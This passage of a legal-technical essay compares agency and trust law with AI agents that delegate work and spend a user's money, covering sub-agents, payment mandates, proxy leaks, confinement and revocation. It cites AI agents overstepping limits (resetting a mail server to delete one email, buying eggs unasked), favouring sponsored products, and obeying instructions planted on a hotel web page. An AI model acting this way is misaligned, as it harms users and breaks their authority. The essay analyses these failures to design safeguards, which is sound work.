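Agency law protects outsiders through apparent authority, which can bind a principal to an act the agent had no permission to do. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), the outsider must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, adds that an agent cannot create this appearance by its own acts alone.

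Suppose the traveller has an account with the hotel chain and has linked the travel program to it. The chain doesn't know about her $600 limit. If the travel program books the $900 room itself, the chain can probably hold her to the price, because she gave it good reason to treat the program's bookings as hers. But if an unknown hotel program claims to be acting for her, the chain cannot rely on apparent authority, because she has done nothing to create that impression. The case is hard if the travel program shares its login with the hotel program, because the chain sees the usual account and doesn't know that a different program is using it.

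Even without apparent authority, the traveller can become bound by accepting the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she knows the price and stays in the room, she has to accept the whole contract. She would owe the hotel the full $900 and have to pursue the travel company for the $300 difference.

Under a spendthrift clause, by contrast, even an honest buyer of the grandson's payments can't make the bank pay. Desai and Riedl explain that agency law could not work like this, because if principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, outsiders would stop dealing with agents, and agents would be useless. The grandmother loses nothing if buyers refuse to deal with her grandson, and would prefer that they did, but the traveller needs hotels to accept her program's bookings.

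A private ban on delegation therefore gives a principal limited protection. It may give the traveller a claim against the travel company, but it doesn't defeat the claim of a hotel that reasonably relied on the appearance of authority. A limit that the hotel can see protects the principal much better, because nobody can reasonably believe an agent has authority when a public registry, like the one proposed for A-corps, shows that it doesn't.

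An outsider may also not know that a principal exists. Desai and Riedl note that an agent who conceals the principal's existence or identity becomes a party to the contract, so the outsider can sue the agent. This encourages human agents to say whom they represent. A hotel-booking program can't be a party to a contract, so the hotel would have to seek a remedy from the company behind it.

### A trustee who hires help

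One trust law rule for trustees fits the travel program better than the spendthrift clause does. Like the program, a trustee manages money for someone else and often needs help.

Trustees originally had to do nearly everything themselves. In Speight v. Gaunt (1883), a trustee gave a stockbroker about £15,000 to buy securities for the trust, and the broker kept the money and went bankrupt. The House of Lords held that the trustee didn't have to replace the money, because a careful businessman would also have used a broker. American law stayed strict for longer. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* quotes a 1957 restatement of trust law that still barred trustees from delegating anything they could reasonably be required to do personally. The rule changed in the 1990s, and section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code now lets trustees delegate if they use reasonable care, skill and caution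 in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the work, and periodically reviewing the agent's performance.

Palkowski thinks a trustee could probably delegate investment decisions to an AI system under these rules, because they focus on the trustee's care and don't require a human agent. However, a trustee may struggle to show that it chose the system carefully if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions. A trustee who didn't monitor the system would also fail the duty to review.

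In Palkowski's case a human trustee hires an AI system, who can then supervise it. In the Lisbon example one program delegates to another, so the travel company has to decide beforehand how the second program will be chosen and supervised. It could keep a list of booking services it has tested, send the $600 limit with every request, and have the travel program check the price before the hotel program confirms. The timing of the check matters more than it does for investments. A trustee can replace a poor fund manager after a quarterly review, but a review after booking is too late for a traveller who has already paid for a non-refundable room.

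The trustee rule and the sub-agent rule can differ on who owes the traveller the $300. Palkowski cites a 2005 Pennsylvania decision that a fiduciary who chooses, instructs and reviews an investment agent properly is not responsible for the agent's decisions. If the travel company did all this and the hotel program overspent because of an obscure bug, the traveller would have to seek the money from the hotel program's company under the trustee rule. Under the sub-agent rule in section 3.15, the travel company would still owe her the money.

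The gentler rule makes sense for a trust, because a trustee who had to pay for every expert's mistake might avoid experts and invest badly. The stricter rule looks better for hotel bookings, because the travel company can spread an occasional $300 loss over thousands of customers, while the traveller has no practical way to prove which of two companies was careless. The trustee's three duties are still a good checklist for designing the software.

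Agency is also the closer fit because the traveller can change her instructions at any time, and the money stays hers until the program spends it. A trustee, by contrast, has legal title to the property and doesn't normally take orders from the beneficiary, so the grandson can't tell the bank what to invest in.

### Kolt on incentives and monitoring

Kolt points out that the Restatement requires both principal and agent to be persons, such as individuals, governments, or organisations that can have rights and obligations. A program that does an agent's work may therefore not be an agent in law. Kolt still finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong with AI agents, including hidden information, unclear authority and disloyalty, but doubts that its usual remedies will work.

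The usual remedies start with incentives, such as a commission that encourages a human agent to do well or the threat of a lawsuit that discourages cheating. Software doesn't necessarily care about money, and programming it to care about its own resources could make matters worse by giving it interests that conflict with its user's. This challenges the A-corp proposal, which relies on agents wanting to protect resources. Kolt also argues that human agents mostly cause trouble through bad motives, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. The hotel program may have misread $600 as the price per night, and a fine would not make it read more accurately.

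Monitoring is difficult too, because AI agents work quickly and on a large scale. The hotel program can finish the booking before the traveller puts her phone down. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, guided by the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. For the Lisbon booking, visibility would at least mean a record of which program did what and for whom.

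These are good reasons to doubt that agency law can control how a program behaves. They matter less for deciding who pays when a program misbehaves. The traveller's claim for $300 depends on what she authorised and what the programs spent, so it is just as strong if neither program can feel regret.

### Desai and Riedl on payment limits

Desai and Riedl agree that penalties don't work on software, but they warn against treating programs as legal agents because companies might use the idea to escape responsibility. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

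They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They criticise Kolt for focusing on the principal and agent and neglecting outsiders, and for testing whether remedies designed for humans work on software instead of asking what software can do better. Their main answer is the application programming interface (API), the fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the request and the bank's system approves the payment.

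In one example, a forgetful historian named Marla asks an agent to buy references on an obscure theory and sets no maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, so the agent reports that it failed, and no court has to decide what the agent reasonably believed.

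The payment for the Lisbon room would probably go through, though, because most credit cards allow a $900 charge. Desai and Riedl mention a real case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees, without asking first. The reporter found out from a card notification. Desai and Riedl point out that a customer can then cancel the order or dispute the charge. But a dispute may not succeed against a hotel that did nothing wrong and held the room.

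A limit set for the task would work much better. If the travel company gave the hotel program a single-use card number capped at $600, the bank would decline the $900 payment and nobody would need to sue. Desai and Riedl suggest coding spending limits into the software, which is the strongest part of their approach, although in this example the bank enforces the limit.

An agent can be disloyal without exceeding a spending limit. Suppose the hotel program finds identical rooms for $500 and $550 and books the more expensive one because that hotel pays the program's company a commission. The payment is under $600, so it passes every check. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose that they are acting for someone. They note that OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 required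 its models to put the deploying company's instructions ahead of the user's. With two programs in the chain, either company's instructions could override the traveller's wishes.

### Can a program owe duties?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go further and argue that AI systems fail nearly every requirement of agency law. They first object that nobody can say who the principal is, because the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds the agent and the user who gives it a task all shape what the agent does. In Lisbon, each of the two programs has its own set of these parties.

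They then examine four duties that agents owe:

| Duty | Evidence that AI agents fall short | What might happen in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Most of 23 language models in one study recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents | The hotel program books the room that pays a commission |
| Disclosure | The tokens used on the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs, and models underestimated their own use | The travel program can't say in advance what the search itself will cost |
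| Care | An agent reset a whole mail server to delete one email | The hotel program cancels the traveller's other bookings to fix a clash of dates |
| Obedience | Agents miss instructions in long tasks, and can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading | The hotel's web page says the limit is now $900, and the program believes it |

Cheong and colleagues, like Kolt, doubt that the threat of liability can fill these gaps, since a program has nothing to lose. An agent completely loyal to its user wouldn't be safe either, because it would ignore its developer's safety rules whenever the user asked.

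Some of this evidence will soon be out of date because models are improving. Human agents also forget instructions and take secret commissions. Planted instructions are a more serious problem, because an agent's authority depends on what the principal wants, and a program may mistake instructions planted by the hotel for the traveller's wishes.

Cheong and colleagues suggest moving responsibility to the companies involved, with strict liability for some kinds of harm. They would also shift the burden of proof to a company that controls the evidence. The travel company and the hotel program's company hold the records of what happened, so they would have to explain the extra $300 or pay it.

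This leads back towards agency law, with the companies as the agents. The travel company is a legal person that can agree to act for the traveller, owe her duties and lose money if it breaks them. Its program is its tool, and the company behind the hotel program is its sub-agent. Most of the objections about assets and deterrence then disappear, and under section 3.15 the travel company is again responsible for the $300. The contract is the weak point, because software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for their products' mistakes and could deny that they are anyone's agent. Courts or legislators would have to decide how far to allow this.

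The approach also does little for a traveller who runs a free travel program on her own computer. No travel company has agreed to act for her, so she has in effect hired the hotel program's company herself. She can still complain if her program passed on the $600 limit and the hotel program ignored it. If her program left the limit out, she probably bears the $300 loss.

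## Can a ban on transfer be enforced?

The hotel program in Lisbon can spend the traveller's money without receiving her card details. It only has to send a bill that the travel program will pay. A delegation depth of zero doesn't prevent this, because the travel program is using its own authority. Spendthrift trusts have the same limit: whoever buys the grandson's payments cannot make the bank pay them, but the grandson can hand over each $1,000 once he has received it.

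### Alice reads the file for Bob

Computer scientists call this acting by proxy. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* explains it with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice can send Bob messages, she can read the file and send him the text. Bob's permissions haven't changed and neither program has broken a rule, but Bob now has the contents of the file.

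A program without a permission can still get the same result if it can communicate with a program that has the permission and acts on its requests. A ban on transfer doesn't prevent this, because it only controls what each program may do directly. People who ask for a ban usually care about what an outsider can make happen, whether directly or through another program.

The designers of an early digital certificate system disagreed about whether such a ban was worth having. According to *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999), one camp wanted no limit on delegation, because a holder could always lend out its secret key or answer requests on somebody else's behalf. This camp also warned that a ban could encourage bad security habits. Lending a key is one such habit, since the borrower can then do everything the key allows.

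Others wanted to cap how many times a permission could be passed from one holder to the next. The group rejected this because nobody could predict how many steps a job would need. The cap also wouldn't limit how many recipients each holder could choose, so a holder with a delegation depth of one could still share the permission with a thousand others.

The group settled on a yes-or-no setting in each certificate for whether the holder may pass the permission on. In Ellison's example, the US Commerce Department lets software manufacturers declare their own products exportable, but forbids them to pass that permission on because it wants a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer. A ban works reasonably well there, because a manufacturer is bound by contract and doesn't want to lend its key. An AI agent may guard its key less carefully. Locking the key in hardware prevents copying, but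 a holder with a network connection can still sign requests for others, and most useful agents have a connection.

A ban can also make a system look safer than it is. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of every program with permission to use a compromised file, but Bob would not appear on that list.

Sometimes the first program doesn't detect that it is acting for someone else's benefit. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) retells a well-known story about a compiler (a program that translates code) that has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save some debugging output and gives the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

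The remedy is for the user to send a permission with the file name, so that the compiler uses the user's permission for the user's request. A complete ban on transfer would prevent this. The compiler would have to use its own, wider permission and judge whether the request is proper, which is the kind of judgment a manipulated agent is worst at. This is a good reason to prefer attenuation to a ban.

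### Sealing off the translator

The surest way to stop a proxy is to remove the connection it would use. If Alice shouldn't share anything with Bob, Miller and colleagues would give her no way to reach him. In the systems they describe, programs can pass a permission only along an existing connection, so two groups of programs with no connection between them can never create one.

Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. You can safely type in your finances because you can see that no wires come out of the box. Similarly, the company with the Hungarian contract could obtain the translation program and run it on a computer with no outside connection, instead of sending the contract to a translation service. The program could then return the text to the coordinator but could not send it to anyone else.

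Lampson (1973) named this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and set out demanding requirements for solving it. The translator must remember nothing between jobs, or it could report the contract to its owner the next time its owner calls it. The customer must also confine every program the translator calls, such as a dictionary program, unless the customer trusts that program. Lampson considered forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but found this impractical.

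Even the bill can carry information. If the translator may charge any whole number of cents up to $600, there are 60,000 possible bills, and one bill can carry up to

log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits,

which is enough for a four-digit code. Lampson's solution is for the customer to work out the bill from published prices, as on a purchase order. The translator then has no choice about the amount and can't use it to send a message. More obscure channels, such as a program's effect on the speed of a shared computer, may cost too much to close completely. Lampson suggests capping how much they can carry. A leak of 16 bits a month would be serious for a short code and trivial for a forty-page contract.

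Confinement suits agents that translate, summarise or calculate, but not a purchasing agent, which has to contact sellers, or a research agent, which reads the web and could encounter a Bob on any page.

### What a spending cap still stops

Say a stranger's agent persuades a purchasing agent with a $500 budget to buy it $120 worth of software. The ban on transfer has failed to keep the benefit from an outsider, but the payment still comes out of the purchasing agent's budget, leaving $380. After three more such purchases it has $20 left, and the next request fails. If w is what the agent has spent on its principal's business, x is what it has spent on outsiders and B is its budget, then

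w + x ≤ B.

The enforcement point only has to check the sum of w and x. It doesn't have to sort purchases between them, which is often impossible from a payment request. A cap on the total therefore works even where a ban on who benefits fails. The principal can still lose the whole $500, so the cap has to be an amount the principal can afford to lose.

Reading has no such natural limit, because an agent that answers questions from the supplier database can answer any number of strangers. A company can create a limit by capping how many records the agent may retrieve. If the database has 10,000 records and the cap is 50 a day, an outsider working through that agent needs at least 200 days to obtain all of them. The cap would also obstruct an agent that needed 300 records in one morning for legitimate work.

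### Paying the landlord instead of the grandson

Trust lawyers deal with the problem partly by keeping cash away from the beneficiary. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides whether to pay and how much. The grandson has no fixed $1,000 a month to promise, so a buyer will offer him very little. Under section 504 of the Uniform Trust Code, most creditors can't force a trustee to make a discretionary payment. Amasa Eaton's creditors were in roughly the same position.

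The trustee can also pay the beneficiary's bills directly. Suppose the bank sends $700 to the grandson's landlord and $60 to his phone company, and gives him the remaining $240. He can still hand cash to his buyer, but at most $240 a month instead of $1,000.

Special needs trusts rely heavily on paying sellers directly. They hold money for a disabled person who also receives public benefits reserved for people with few resources, mainly Medicaid and Supplemental Security Income in the United States. Cash from the trust would usually reduce the income benefit, and a right to demand the money could end eligibility. The trustee therefore buys things for the beneficiary, such as a phone plan or a training course. The main purpose is to preserve the benefits, but the arrangement also leaves the beneficiary with little cash to give away.

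Even when the trustee pays for things directly, the grandson can pass the benefit to someone else. He can ask for a television and sell it, or let a friend sleep in the flat. The risk depends on the purchase, since a training course in his name is hard to pass on but a gift card is almost as easy to pass on as cash.

Someone also has to check the bills. A trustee who gets twenty bills a month and spends ten minutes on each needs more than three hours. That may be reasonable for one beneficiary, but an AI purchasing agent can produce twenty bills in a minute, so software has to do most of the checking.

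### Approving the payee, the purpose and the amount

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user approve a purchase in a form that other companies' software can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this approval a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the company that supplies the card or other payment method checks it.

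If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If the user won't be present, they sign an "open" mandate in advance that contains only limits. The agent later fills in a specific purchase and signs it, and the other companies check the purchase against the limits. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user signs must not run on a language model, and all the checks must run in ordinary, predictable code.

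A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows an agent to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and the agent makes a purchase for $199. The user can combine several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What the software checks | What an outsider might still get |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Whether the seller is on a list | Goods from a listed seller |
| Amount range | Whether a single payment is within the range | Several payments, if the user allows repeats |
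| Budget | Whether this payment and all earlier ones exceed a total | Anything within the total |
| Reference | Whether the payment belongs to the purchase the user approved | The goods, after delivery |
| Execution date | Whether the payment falls within a set period | Purchases during that period |

These limits are much more like paying the grandson's bills directly than banning transfer. A stranger can't get $120 of software from an unlisted seller, but may be able to get something the user has already approved. AP2 allows developers to define further limits, so a travel company could require the guest's name on a hotel booking to match the traveller's. That would do much to control who benefits from a room, but it wouldn't control who benefits from a purchase such as printer paper.

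AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the previous one has been rejected, so that it can't use the same approval for several purchases. A manipulated agent might ignore that rule, so the companies checking payments need their own record of earlier payments.

The specification defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. If one company writes 20000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $20,000.

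In its developer documentation, Dakota, a payments company, addresses a different mistake. Its system allows a separate budget for each payee. An agent allowed to pay three suppliers $200 each can spend $600, and adding a fourth supplier raises this to $800 even though nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the total amount or the number of payments, before anyone can add a payee. Replacing one supplier with another counts as adding one, since the new supplier starts with an unspent budget. Only a ceiling on the amount directly caps the money at risk.

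None of this is standard practice yet. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, although its designers think the protocol could support it. For now, a travel program following the specification would have to make the hotel program's payment itself or ask the traveller to sign a new mandate. In *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Nawrocki (2026) reported in April that Google had added payments without the user present and was handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. The alliance is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent but still has to evaluate and further develop both, according to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

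Sellers also have to take part. Under *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping, mandates take effect only if both the seller and the shopping platform support them. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments for comment. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), from the news site PYMNTS, explains that sellers, card issuers and card networks don't routinely share what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Another PYMNTS article, *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), predicts that no single protocol will win. A company can therefore strictly enforce a payee list on its own payment systems, but it can't yet assume that every seller will check a payment's purpose.

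### A stolen permission

For an AI agent, an involuntary transfer is more likely to be a theft than a seizure by a creditor. In such a theft, someone copies the credential that proves the agent's permission and uses it.

Some credentials work for whoever has them, like cash. Others contain the holder's public key, and an agent can use them only by signing with the matching secret key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. AP2 requires this for every open mandate. A mandate that the user signed for one particular basket needs this protection less, because it authorises only that purchase.

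Tying a credential to a key doesn't help if the thief takes the key too. Hardware can prevent the key from being stolen, but someone who controls the agent can still get it to sign requests. This is another case of acting by proxy, but it is better for the owner than a stolen key because the thief's access ends when the owner shuts the agent down. The signature doesn't identify who prompted the request, so a log may show only that the agent made 40 unusual purchases.

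Theft of a permission is also harder to notice than theft of money. A missing $120 shows up in the accounts, but an agent whose database access has been copied can still read the database. Lampson made a similar point, that a program that does bad work leaves the customer with faulty results as evidence, while one that leaks data usually leaves no sign.

### Revocation that arrives late

When the owner notices a problem and revokes the grant, the revocation may not take effect right away. Ellison compares early revocation lists to the printed books of bad card numbers that supermarkets once kept at the checkout. A clerk would accept a cancelled card until the next book arrived. Digital lists have the same delay, and an attacker who can block their delivery can make it longer. An issuer that updates its list at fixed intervals is in effect choosing how long other people may rely on information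 it knows to be false.

For a budget, the loss after revocation is easy to bound. If the agent can spend at most r dollars a minute, the companies it pays update their lists every T minutes, and R dollars remain in its budget, then

loss after revocation ≤ min(R, rT).

If an agent spends $20 a minute and updates come every 15 minutes, it can spend up to $300 after its owner revokes the grant, or $120 if that is all it has left. A company could nearly eliminate the delay by having sellers check every payment with the issuer, but then no payment could go through while the issuer was unreachable. It could also issue grants that last only five minutes, which would limit the loss to $100 without any list. AP2 similarly recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

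Miller and colleagues describe another method, from 1974. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a resource, Alice gives him access to a small program she controls, which forwards his requests. When she switches the forwarding off, Bob loses access immediately, and so does anyone he has shared it with, because all their requests go through that program. She still can't make Bob forget what he has read, or recall a payment he has already made.

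Sub-agents complicate enforcement because they may keep running after their parent stops. Suppose the coordinator's grant lasts until 6 p.m. and the coordinator gives the translator one that expires at the same time. At 2 p.m. the company revokes the coordinator's grant. Attenuation guarantees only that the translator's grant ends by 6 p.m., so the translator could keep its access for another four hours. An enforcement point can prevent this if, on every request, it checks that each grant further up the chain is still valid.

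That check doesn't help if the coordinator has crashed, because its grant is still valid. The company could instead give the translator a five-minute grant that expires unless the coordinator renews it. But a brief fault could then interrupt a sub-agent partway through a step, such as after it has paid for a hotel room but before it has saved the confirmation. A safer rule would let the sub-agent finish or undo its current step, but not start another.

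A ban on transfer is most useful in practice here. A translator that has no grant of its own and gets each page through the coordinator loses access as soon as the coordinator stops, however that happens. It may keep running and still have the pages it received, but it can't request more.

Whether a company can stop the translator itself depends on who runs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. A company can shut down every agent in its own system. If another company runs the translator, the first company can refuse the translator's further requests and ask the other company to stop it. On an open network, the first company may not know whom to ask.

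### Measuring what gets through a ban

Most tests of agent security, including Muruaga's tests of APC, count how many forbidden actions the software blocks. Under a ban on transfer, it is more useful to measure how much an outsider obtains through actions that the rules allow. The nine DelegateGuard leaks, for example, went out in code review comments that the agent had permission to post.

An experiment could use two agents in a closed test environment with invented records and play money. The insider has a grant, and the outsider has none but needs information or purchases that the grant covers. Researchers would run the same tasks under five conditions:

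- The outsider works alone.
- The insider may pass on its grant.
- The insider may not pass on its grant, but the agents can exchange messages.
- The same ban applies, with added limits on payee, purpose and amount.
- The same ban applies, and the agents have no way to communicate.

Let E be the share of the outsider's tasks that succeed. The fraction of the effect that gets through the ban is then

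ρ = (E_ban − E_alone) / (E_free − E_alone),

where E_free is the success rate when the insider may pass on its grant. If ρ is 0, the ban stops everything that sharing would have added, and if ρ is 1, it stops nothing. For example, if the outsider succeeds in 2 percent of tasks alone, 82 percent with free sharing and 74 percent under the ban, then ρ = 72/80 = 0.9. With 100 runs in each condition, the gap between 82 and 74 percent could easily be chance, as it is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 400 runs it would be about 2.7.

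The insider's behaviour matters as much as the rules. Researchers should test one insider told to cooperate, one that is merely helpful and one told to refuse outsiders. In their worst-case analysis, Miller and Shapiro assume that every program passes on whatever it can, which gives an upper limit on how much can leak. If the insider can read 1,000 records and send free text to the outsider, the limit is all 1,000. The experiment would show how much less real agents pass on.

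Researchers should report reading and spending separately, and measure how much of its own work the insider still completes. If a cooperative insider can send free text, acting by proxy will probably keep ρ close to 1 for reading. ρ could also be high for spending, but total spending should never exceed the insider's budget. If the results are similar with an insider that is merely helpful, a company would gain more from tighter caps and fewer open channels than from a stricter ban on transfer.

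## Who bears the loss if creditors cannot reach an agent's resources?

A tight cap on an agent's budget limits what its principal can lose, but other people can lose far more. Suppose a shop gives an ordering agent a $5,000 budget and access to a supplier's order system, and the agent deletes records that cost the supplier $40,000 to restore. If the supplier can claim only against the budget, it bears at least $35,000 of the loss, or all $40,000 if a spendthrift clause protects the budget.

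### Why the two restraints go together

Trust law doesn't let a beneficiary keep an interest away from creditors while staying free to sell it. *Partial Spendthrift Trusts* (Williams, 1946) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a wife left property in trust for her husband. The trustee had to give it to anyone the husband named, but his creditors were to get none of it. The court refused to protect the property from his creditors. Courts enforce spendthrift clauses out of respect for the giver's wishes, and the wife had let her husband decide who got the property. He could have used it to pay his debts, so he was in effect its owner.

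Unlike a spendthrift trust, a limit on an AI agent should stop it from giving resources away while still letting creditors reach them. A shop that entrusts $5,000 to its agent wants to stop the agent from giving the money to a stranger, but that is no reason to keep it from a supplier the agent has harmed. The limit even helps the supplier, because money the agent can't give away is still there to collect.

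Trust law is divided on whether a settlor may restrain a beneficiary's own transfers without also restraining creditors. Section 502 of the Uniform Trust Code requires both restraints. Kent (2006), in *Creditors' Rights in Trusts*, finds the same requirement in the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of court-made trust law. But Austin Scott, who wrote a leading treatise on trusts, thought it clear that a settlor could forbid the beneficiary to sell an interest and still let creditors reach it. Williams agreed, reasoning that such a clause takes nothing from outsiders and leaves the beneficiary better off than with no gift.

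Some states are closer to Scott's view. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Restraint upon alienation* validates a restraint on voluntary transfer and limits only the restraint against creditors. Michigan's definition of a spendthrift provision, which Greenleaf Trust quotes, covers a term that restrains "either" kind of transfer. The Michigan Legislature's *Spendthrift provision* makes such provisions enforceable without requiring both restraints, although a settlor who writes only "spendthrift trust" gets both.

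The shop can still ban transfers by its agent, because the budget is the shop's own money and section 502 governs only beneficial interests in trusts. The rule would matter if the shop put the budget into a trust, or if a legislature used section 502 as the template for a law on agents. Such a law would shut out the supplier as well as the stranger unless the drafters removed the requirement to restrain involuntary transfers along with voluntary ones.

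### Creditors who get past the clause

Section 503 of the code lists three kinds of creditors who can collect from a trust despite a spendthrift clause: a child, spouse or former spouse with a support order; someone with a judgment for services that protected the beneficiary's interest (typically a lawyer); and a state or the federal government where a statute allows it. Even these creditors can get only a court order against present or future payments, and the court may leave the beneficiary some of the money.

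Kent illustrates how short this list is with a hypothetical grandson who carelessly causes a car crash. The grandson then owes money to the person he injured, the hospital that saved his life, a credit card company and his child.

| Creditor | Uniform Trust Code | Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|
| Child owed support | Can collect from the trust | Can collect from the trust |
| Hospital that treated him | Shut out | Can collect from the trust |
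| Person he injured | Shut out | Courts may decide |
| Credit card company | Shut out | Shut out |

The injured person is a tort victim, someone harmed by a wrong other than a broken contract. The code's drafters considered an exception for tort victims and decided against it. The Colorado Bar Association's *Creditor Claims; Spendthrift; and Discretionary Trusts* points out that adopting the code also stops courts from creating the exception themselves, because section 502 bars every creditor the code doesn't except. Maine's list of exceptions is even shorter than the code's, since its section 503, as enacted, contains none of its own and only refers to three other sections. Mississippi's supreme court created an exception in 1997 for victims of gross negligence and deliberate wrongs, but Kent reports that the legislature overruled it.

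### Two victims who collected nothing from a trust

*Scheffel v. Krueger*, decided by the Supreme Court of New Hampshire in 2001, began when a mother sued Kyle Krueger for sexually assaulting her child, filming the assault and broadcasting the video on the internet. He did not defend the case, and the trial court ordered him to pay $551,286.25. Krueger's grandmother had set up a trust for him in 1985. It paid him all its income at least quarterly, and he could not draw on the principal himself until he turned fifty in 2016.

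The mother tried to collect from the trust and lost. New Hampshire's statute made only two exceptions to a spendthrift clause, one for trusts that people set up for themselves and one for transfers that defraud creditors. The court held that it could not add a third on public policy grounds because the legislature had already settled the policy. The mother also argued that the trust had lost its purpose because Krueger would probably spend years in prison, but the court accepted the trial judge's finding that the trust could still support him there and after his release.

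Maryland had no such statute, so the Supreme Court of Maryland had more freedom in *Duvall v. McGee* (2003). James McGee had been convicted of felony murder for taking part in a robbery in which Katherine Ryon was killed. He agreed to a $600,000 judgment in favour of her estate, including $500,000 in punitive damages. His late mother had left him a trust worth about $877,000. As part of the settlement, Ryon's estate gave up any claim to his regular payments from the trust. It then tried to collect from the principal but got nothing.

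The estate argued that the usual defence of spendthrift trusts, that lenders can look up the terms before they lend, doesn't apply to a murder victim. The court quoted Scott's similar example of a man about to be hit by a car, who has no chance to check the driver's finances, but was unpersuaded. Maryland already allowed former wives, children and tax collectors to reach spendthrift trusts, but the court said that these exceptions rested on the special nature of support and taxes, not on whether the claimant could have read the trust.

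That explains why the earlier exceptions don't automatically cover tort victims, but it is a weak reason to refuse them a new one. Erwin Griswold, another authority on these trusts, rejected the argument that a giver may set any terms. As Kent summarises him, the law already limits gifts in many ways, for instance by guaranteeing a surviving spouse a share, so a court always has to ask whether a particular restriction is good policy. American courts have mostly left that question to legislatures or decided it in the beneficiary's favour. In 2017, Delaware's supreme court enforced a spendthrift clause even though the claims arose from the beneficiary's breaches of fiduciary duty, according to Morris Nichols' *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust Int'l of Del* (2017).

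The case for letting tort victims collect is stronger for agents than for trusts. Scott conceded that the victim is no worse off than if the wrongdoer had never had any money. This is a fair defence of the grandmother's trust, since her money didn't cause the assault, but a poor one of an agent's budget. The shop provides that budget to make a profit, and it pays for the computing time and outside services the agent needs to act, so without the $5,000 the supplier might still have its records.

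### A trust for oneself

The traditional rule is much stricter when the person who funds a trust, the settlor, is also its beneficiary. Under section 505 of the code, the settlor's creditors can reach the most that the trustee could pay to the settlor or spend for the settlor's benefit, even if the trust has a spendthrift clause. The creditors don't have to prove that the settlor intended to defraud them. If the settlor can revoke the trust and take the money back, creditors can reach all of it during the settlor's lifetime.

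Most people who fund an agent do so for their own benefit. Suppose the shop's owner puts the $5,000 into a trust, and the trustee uses it to pay for an agent that works for her. She is both settlor and beneficiary. If the supplier wins a judgment against her, it can reach the whole $5,000, even if the agent's budget is described as non-transferable, because the trustee could have spent all of it for her.

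If the owner's grandmother had funded the agent, the owner would be in Krueger's position and the supplier would probably get nothing. But the code treats anyone with a power to withdraw trust money as though they had put it there. So if the owner can withdraw all the money in the agent's account whenever she likes, the supplier can reach it too, no matter who deposited it. This is a good test for agents because it depends on who controls the money, so an owner can't easily avoid it by having a relative make the deposit.

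Some states let people use a spendthrift clause to shield their own money from creditors. Kent counted six in 2006: Alaska, Delaware, Rhode Island, Nevada, Utah and South Dakota. The Social Security Administration (2014) added Hawaii, which, like Nevada, sets conditions. It found that California refuses to enforce such clauses and that Arizona enforces them only for certain trusts for disabled people. New Hampshire changed its law after the Scheffel case, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Creditor's Claim Against a Settlor of an Irrevocable Trust* now lets creditors reach the settlor's interest only where no spendthrift provision covers it. An owner who wanted to keep an agent's budget from the people the agent harms could therefore look for a trustee in a state that allows these clauses, although a court elsewhere might not apply that state's law.

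### The Roman peculium

Roman law also dealt with agents who could not own property. A master could allot a slave a fund called a peculium, and a father could do the same for a child under his legal power. The fund might be a few coins or a whole business. The dependant managed it, but the master or father still owned it.

The Roman jurist Gaius describes the rules on slaves' debts in his second-century textbook, the *Institutes*. Someone who contracted with a slave could sue the master, but only up to the value of the peculium, the fund the master let the slave manage, plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. A master who had ordered the transaction owed the full amount. In valuing the peculium, the master could first deduct what the slave owed him. If he knew the slave was trading with the fund, he lost that priority and had to share the trading assets with the other creditors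 in proportion to their claims.

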